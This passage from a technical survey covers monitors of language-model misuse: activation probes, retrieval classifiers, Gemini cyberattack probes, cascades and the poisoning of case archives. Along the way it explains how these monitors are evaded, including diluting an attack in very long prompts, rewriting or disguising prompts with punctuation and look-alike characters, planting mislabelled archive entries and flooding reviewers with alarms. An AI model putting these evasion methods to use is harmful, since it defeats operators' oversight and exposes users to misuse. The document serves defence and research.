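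An operator can make relabeling an archive easier by storing two labels for each request, one for whether it is harmful and one for what a named version of the model did with it. After an update, only the second label needs to be redone. If the new model refuses a jailbreak that worked on the old one, the request should still be labeled harmful, since the next update may make the jailbreak work again.

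### Describing a request by its angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos, at Qualcomm AI Research, tried to avoid the problem by choosing $k$ example texts, called anchors, and running them through every model. The monitor then describes each request by its angles to the anchors rather than by the model's own coordinates.

To avoid choosing a layer, they join the vectors from all layers of a model into one long vector $g(x)$. The angle between request $x$ and anchor $a_j$ is

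$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(a_j) \rVert}\right)$$

and the request becomes the list $[r_1(x), \ldots, r_k(x)]$. It has $k$ numbers for every model, whatever the model's size. Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors and trained an ordinary probe on the angles.

In a model with only two coordinates, three anchors (a phishing email, a recipe and a customer complaint) might point at 0°, 90° and 45°. A new request that points at 20° is then 20°, 70° and 25° from them. If a second model rotates all these directions by 60°, the request's coordinates change from (0.94, 0.34) to (0.17, 0.98), but its angles to the anchors stay the same. A rule that raises an alarm when a request is at least 30° closer to the phishing email than to the recipe therefore works on both models, but a rule about the first coordinate would not.

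Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the angles match only approximately. Bakker and Louizos tested how much this matters by training a probe on one model and applying it to others without any labels from them. They report the share of AUROC above chance that survived:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{same model}} - 0.5}$$

On average, transferred probes kept 99% of their performance when predicting which answer a model would choose in a quiz, 91% when predicting the correct answer, 88% when predicting whether a maths solution would succeed, and 85% when detecting unsafe answers. These results come from testing each candidate probe on several other models with labels and transferring the best one. Without this selection, the maths figure falls from 88% to 79%.

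The losses are larger at a fixed false-alarm rate. In a related test, a probe predicted whether a model's own answer was safe. At a 10% false-alarm rate, its detection rate on one dataset fell from 82% on the same model to 61% after transfer.

Some transfers failed completely. A probe for maths solutions scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is near chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also failed on Llama-3.2-3B, whose own probe worked well. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful subjects, the AUROC for unsafe answers fell to 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. Both figures are very uncertain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe answers, which also shows how quickly labels about behaviour can go out of date. An operator would have needed labelled cases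 from the new model to discover any of these failures.

For updates of a single model, the results are more encouraging. These are the average AUROC points lost after fine-tuning the two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests:

| | Ordinary probe | Angles, layers combined | Angles, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 6.5 to 13.0 |

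Angles from single layers did worse than ordinary probes in most of the Qwen2.5-7B tests, so combining layers may account for much of the benefit. An ordinary probe trained on the same combined layers would have settled this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether to run the anchors through the updated model or keep their old vectors. When layers were combined, new vectors made little difference on Qwen2.5-7B and were sometimes worse on Qwen2.5-3B. With single layers on Qwen2.5-7B, new vectors roughly halved the loss in most tests. These results are only weak evidence against rerunning an archive, because the probe in these tests had learned its rule from the old angles, and a rerun archive has no such rule to preserve.

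### Keeping the text or only the vectors

Rerunning the archive through an updated model requires the original text, which is some of the most sensitive material an operator holds. The harmful cases include working jailbreaks, and the benign ones include customers' contracts and medical questions. Deleting the text and keeping only the vectors makes rerunning impossible and protects privacy less than it seems to.

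*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token vector in a standard language model. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one produces a match. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later token in turn. For a 1,000-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes at most 100 million trials, compared with $100{,}000^{1{,}000}$ possible prompts.

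Other attacks work on long and private texts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from models' internal states, and its tests included medical dialogues. Even adding enough noise to the states to badly damage the model's output did not stop the attack from recovering text with a similar meaning. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, conclude that the last-layer states of GPT-2, a small, older model, "are as sensitive as the original text".

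Most archives keep only the last token's vector, which is safer than keeping every token's. Nikolaou and colleagues show that one vector is enough in principle to identify the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering it to future work. Dingeto found that a probe reading a single position in Qwen2.5-7B recovered the general topic about three times as accurately as specific facts. But the topic alone may be private, as with a question about an illness. Anyone with the vector and the model can also check a guess by running the guessed text through the model and comparing the resulting vector with the stored one. If the stored prompt is a standard letter with one unknown name, they can try a list of names.

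Stored vectors need the same access controls and deletion dates as the text they came from. If a customer asks the operator to delete a conversation, the operator should delete its vectors too.

Researchers who use public data can avoid storing the text. Shire and Kim released identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of each prompt) instead of the prompts, and left out the activations, which took up 209 GiB. Anyone can download the public prompts, check them against the hashes and recompute the activations. An operator could likewise store only identifiers and hashes for any part of an archive that comes from public datasets. Hashes don't help with private text, because nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash.

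For private cases, a reviewer could write a substitute that keeps the attack but changes the names and other details. The operator would check that the substitute has nearly the same neighbours as the original, then delete the original and its vectors. The operator can run the substitute through every later model. A substitute that contains a working jailbreak is still dangerous, so the harmful cases in the archive need tight access controls whatever their source.

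An operator might need even less text by using public texts as anchors and storing each private case only as its 300 angles, which a new model's angles could then match approximately. Bakker and Louizos tested probes on such angles, but not lookups, so an operator would first have to check whether neighbours stay the same after an update. The angles would also need protection, because someone could still use them to confirm a guessed prompt.

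## Class-RAG and the Gemini probes: defending against attackers who adapt

Attackers can change their methods at any time, including between updates to a model. Meta's Class-RAG addresses this with a library of labelled examples, to which staff can add a new attack as soon as they find it. Google DeepMind's probes for the Gemini models have no library, so their training has to cover as many kinds of attack as possible in advance.

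### A library that staff can edit

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation classifier that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a language model relevant stored text along with each new input. The classifier has a library of prompts, each stored with a safe or unsafe label, a short explanation and a text embedding. For each new prompt, it finds the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters then uses all four to classify the new prompt.

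The library doesn't store activations from the model that Class-RAG protects, so an operator can replace that model without rebuilding the library. Class-RAG retrieves two safe and two unsafe neighbours for every prompt, so the classifier has to work out which ones matter instead of counting votes. Class-RAG should depend less on the exact neighbours than kNNGuard or SALLIE do, but it needs a language model call for every prompt.

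A change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. Chen and colleagues say that operators could update the library in production to fix urgent problems, but they don't report that Meta did so.

### What added examples and disguised text did

In the main test of new examples, Chen and colleagues built the classifier and its library of 7,050 entries from one collection of prompts and tested them on another, called I2P++. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect ranking. Adding 1,691 examples from outside collections to the library raised AUPRC from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining.

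They also tested smaller additions, averaging the results over ordinary prompts and eight kinds of disguised text:

| Examples added | 0 | 212 | 425 | 850 | 1,691 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUPRC on I2P++ | 0.235 | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.577 | 0.677 |

Chen and colleagues chose the first 212 examples by grouping similar prompts and keeping the most central one in each group. These examples account for 60% of the total gain, so a small, varied selection can provide much of the improvement.

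The harmless prompts in I2P++ are all captions of photographs, while the unsafe ones come from a different source, which makes the test easier. The classifier may just have learned from a few added captions that captions are safe, which wouldn't help against a new attack.

Poorly matched examples can worsen classification. The average AUPRC was 0.303 without retrieved examples and 0.235 with four examples from the original library. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found a related problem in five guard models. Adding a single harmless, irrelevant document made their judgements noticeably less reliable.

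Some disguises also worked well against Class-RAG. Even with the larger library, inserting stray punctuation into the I2P++ prompts lowered AUPRC from 0.791 to 0.318, and swapping letters for similar-looking characters lowered it to 0.549. An operator could probably undo much of this by cleaning up the text first. But these disguises are fixed, and a real attacker would try another one after each failure.

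### Later retrieval classifiers

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system that TikTok has used on live traffic. It flags new videos that are close to a few examples of a harmful trend. On three live trends with 486 videos in total, it caught 96% to 100% of the videos, while the existing classifier caught less than 3%. TikTok could respond to a new trend within one day, compared with an average of five days for retraining. These results show how well the system finds more videos from a trend that staff have already identified, which is easier than finding a new kind of harm.

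*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to a nearest-neighbour vote, using 40,000 labelled posts from the social media company Xiaohongshu. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold and votes only if the new post meets it. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. This fixes a weakness of kNNGuard and SALLIE, whose votes return a score however far away the neighbours are. On a service with varied traffic, though, it could send reviewers many unmatched posts.

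Lu and colleagues also tested a policy change that altered the correct labels of a fifth of the posts. After they updated the library, CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. Class-RAG's fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, but the comparison is fair only if its library received the same new labels. Updating the library also requires someone to decide which old cases need new labels.

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, avoid relabelling by retrieving passages of the written policy instead of past cases. They added three groups to a hate speech policy, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.972 on posts about them. But removing protection for homeless people also lowered detection of hateful posts about Trump voters, who were still protected, from 94% to 85%. An operator should therefore retest the whole policy after changing one part of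 it.

Retrieved examples don't help every classifier. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieving five similar labelled posts consistently improved Jev, the commercial decision model that did well in the tests by Mishra and colleagues. Retrieving examples made another model, Laya, worse at separating offensive from harmless posts on two datasets and better on a third.

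### Finding one request in a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid because security staff and students ask questions that look much like an attacker's.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

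$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the learned direction. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −0.2, and the probe raises an alarm above zero. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.32 and the alarm fires. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.199 and the attack gets through.

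Kramár and colleagues trained their probes mainly on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

Their new designs use the highest score instead of an overall average. A small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector $y_j$. The MultiMax probe then has several learned directions $v_h$, called heads, and adds up the highest score for each:

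$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Adding harmless text can't lower this score. But a maximum over 900,000 tokens has many chances to be high by accident, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

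| | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.5% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The selected probe nearly solves the problem of long prompts, as long as the harmful request is concentrated in one place. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at similar designs based on maximum scores.

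### Prompts rewritten to hide an attack

The probes still miss many disguised attacks, as the last column of the table shows. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack to disguise it, then checked that the monitored model's reply was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts, almost as many as the simpler probes did and twice as many as Flash did.

Kramár and colleagues call these prompts adaptive, but they were rewritten the same way for every monitor. An attacker who repeatedly tried to evade one monitor could succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

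The probe is similarly weak on conversations that become harmful gradually over several turns, where it missed 26% of attacks. The harm may not be visible in any ten-token window, so a design that works on long prompts may not help. But the probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, so it's worth running both.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a monitor that uses little compute on all traffic and one that uses more on some of it. McKenzie and colleagues argued earlier for cascades that start with a probe. They sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of cases this way worked as well as using it alone on all of them. Their cascades matched several language models with a half to a third of the compute.

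That way of choosing cases suits their tests, in which half the cases were high-stakes. On a live service where harm is rare, the median request is harmless, so this method would send the language model the wrong requests.

Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

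When Flash judged about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and it cost less than a tenth as much as using Flash on every prompt. At another setting, it did better than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

The error in this comparison also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a cascade can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. A disguised attack that scores below $\tau_1$ never reaches the language model, however good that model is. An operator should also send the language model a random sample of low-scoring requests.

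A service that receives 10 million requests a day and sends 8% of them on to a language model would still make 800,000 calls a day. If it relied on the selected probe alone, the probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts would mean about 70,000 false alarms a day.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this deployment, but the live system may differ from every probe and cascade they tested. Their tests also cover only inputs, so they don't show how well a probe would catch an agent that starts an attack partway through a task.

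### Protecting the archive itself

Attackers can also target the archive, because it changes often and each change can affect the next verdict. Most of the defences below are ordinary security practice.

The most direct attack is to make a harmful input resemble stored benign cases. Attackers who optimise against a known activation monitor can defeat it. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using a probe as one layer among several, and the same advice applies to an archive. The layers should work differently, so an input that evades one may still trigger another.

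*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a system that reads only text. The system compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks, then has a language model check the remaining prompts against written summaries of known attack strategies. When Chang and colleagues reworded jailbreaks to look less like the stored ones, more of them got past the first check, but the second check caught enough of these that overall detection rose slightly.

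Wrong labels are also a danger, whether an attacker plants them or a reviewer makes a mistake. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by swapping every label in the Class-RAG library and removing the explanations. The verdict changed from safe to unsafe for 99.5% of safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.3% of unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. A plain vote has no such training, so it would count a harmful case stored as benign as a full benign neighbour.

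An attacker would normally control only a few archive entries, but a few can be enough to change the result of a vote if they are close together. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases can overwhelm a vote and amplify a labelling error. In a vote among 16 neighbours, nine copies of one mislabelled case would decide the result. Removing near-duplicates before they enter the archive limits this risk.

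Restricting who can add entries is the most important protection against planted labels. GuardrailAgent automatically collects jailbreaks from public datasets without human review, using popularity as a sign of quality. Anyone who can publish a popular dataset could influence the library. An operator who stores a prompt as benign whenever a user complains about a block takes a similar risk, because any user can then add benign labels to the archive.

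*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the security company Sangfor that deliberately keeps a person at this point. Staff must confirm each new threat before the system generates training data from it. The human work takes about two hours per threat, which Ming and colleagues accept because it makes the system "hard to poison".

Even with restricted access, an authorised reviewer can make a mistake, so each entry needs a record of where the case came from and who labelled it. If a dataset or account turns out to be unreliable, the operator can then remove everything that came from it.

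An operator should also test each proposed entry on held-out cases that the person adding the entry can't edit. TikTok's system measures how often an example's past matches were correct before using it online, and Lu and colleagues set each case's threshold by checking how many safe posts it would flag. Such checks catch entries that cause false alarms. To catch a harmful case stored as benign, the operator must also include known attacks in the held-out set and check that the monitor still detects them.

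An attacker can also flood reviewers with alarms from harmless requests, without touching the archive. Suppose five accounts produce 10,000 alarms in a day while 495 other accounts produce one each. If reviewers pick alarms at random, about 95% of those they read will come from the five accounts, compared with only 1% if they first pick an account at random and then one of its alarms. Reserving part of each day's reviews for accounts picked at random keeps some attention on the other users, although an attacker with thousands of accounts could still take up many of those reviews.

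### Stopping repeats and stopping new attacks

kNNGuard can rebuild its archive in under 10 seconds, but a quick update only helps against attacks that resemble the new entry. How far the protection extends depends on what the operator does with the first example.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 variants for each strategy and fine-tuned a guard model on the results. Successful attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 when attackers used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used modified versions.

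Most of that protection came from the variants. Without them, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another guard, which used the five most similar examples much as Class-RAG does, improved less. The modified attacks still used the same six basic strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guards would block a new one.

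The newer GuardrailAgent builds its library from attacks it missed. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% with an empty library to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It soon caught nearly all attacks built from a fixed template, because prompts from the same template have much the same meaning. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Even with its full library and all its tools, it caught only 70% to 91% of those attacks.

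It also learns only from attacks that its input check misses and its output check catches. In a test on jailbreaks that had produced unsafe answers, the output check caught 16% of the attacks that the input check had missed. The other 84% would never have entered the library. Fraud teams face the same gap when they learn only from flagged cases.

Retraining takes longer but can cover more. Sangfor's system starts with at least 30 examples of a threat, generates about 4,000 training cases and retrains a small guard model. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language with little training data. The retrained model also reached F1 scores of 92% to 97% on independently produced versions of three attack techniques.

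Both approaches depend on someone noticing the attack. Ming and colleagues tested a rival system, AdaptiveGuard, that updates itself when an input looks unfamiliar. Two new categories of misinformation never triggered an update because the posts looked like ordinary text. An archive of only benign cases could miss them for the same reason.

Sangfor uses a nearest-neighbour lookup to search for new threats, but not to raise an alarm about each request. It uses text embeddings to measure each conversation's average distance to its ten nearest training examples, and keeps conversations whose average distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples. It then groups similar conversations and shows staff only the groups with at least 30 members. This greatly reduces false alarms, but a rare attack may never appear in 30 conversations. Sangfor learns about most new categories of harm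 from its customers.

If an operator is slow to discover an attack, it can matter little whether updating the defence takes ten seconds or a day. An attack that succeeds 100 times a day and is found after 20 days has succeeded 2,000 times, and a day of retraining adds only 100 more. The operator can also store the confirmed case at once to block close repeats while generating variants and retraining. Probes can benefit from small updates too. McKenzie and colleagues improved theirs with 32 labelled examples from the new setting.

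Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm. If one answer could cause a disaster, the monitor has to catch the attack the first time, when the archive has no example of it.
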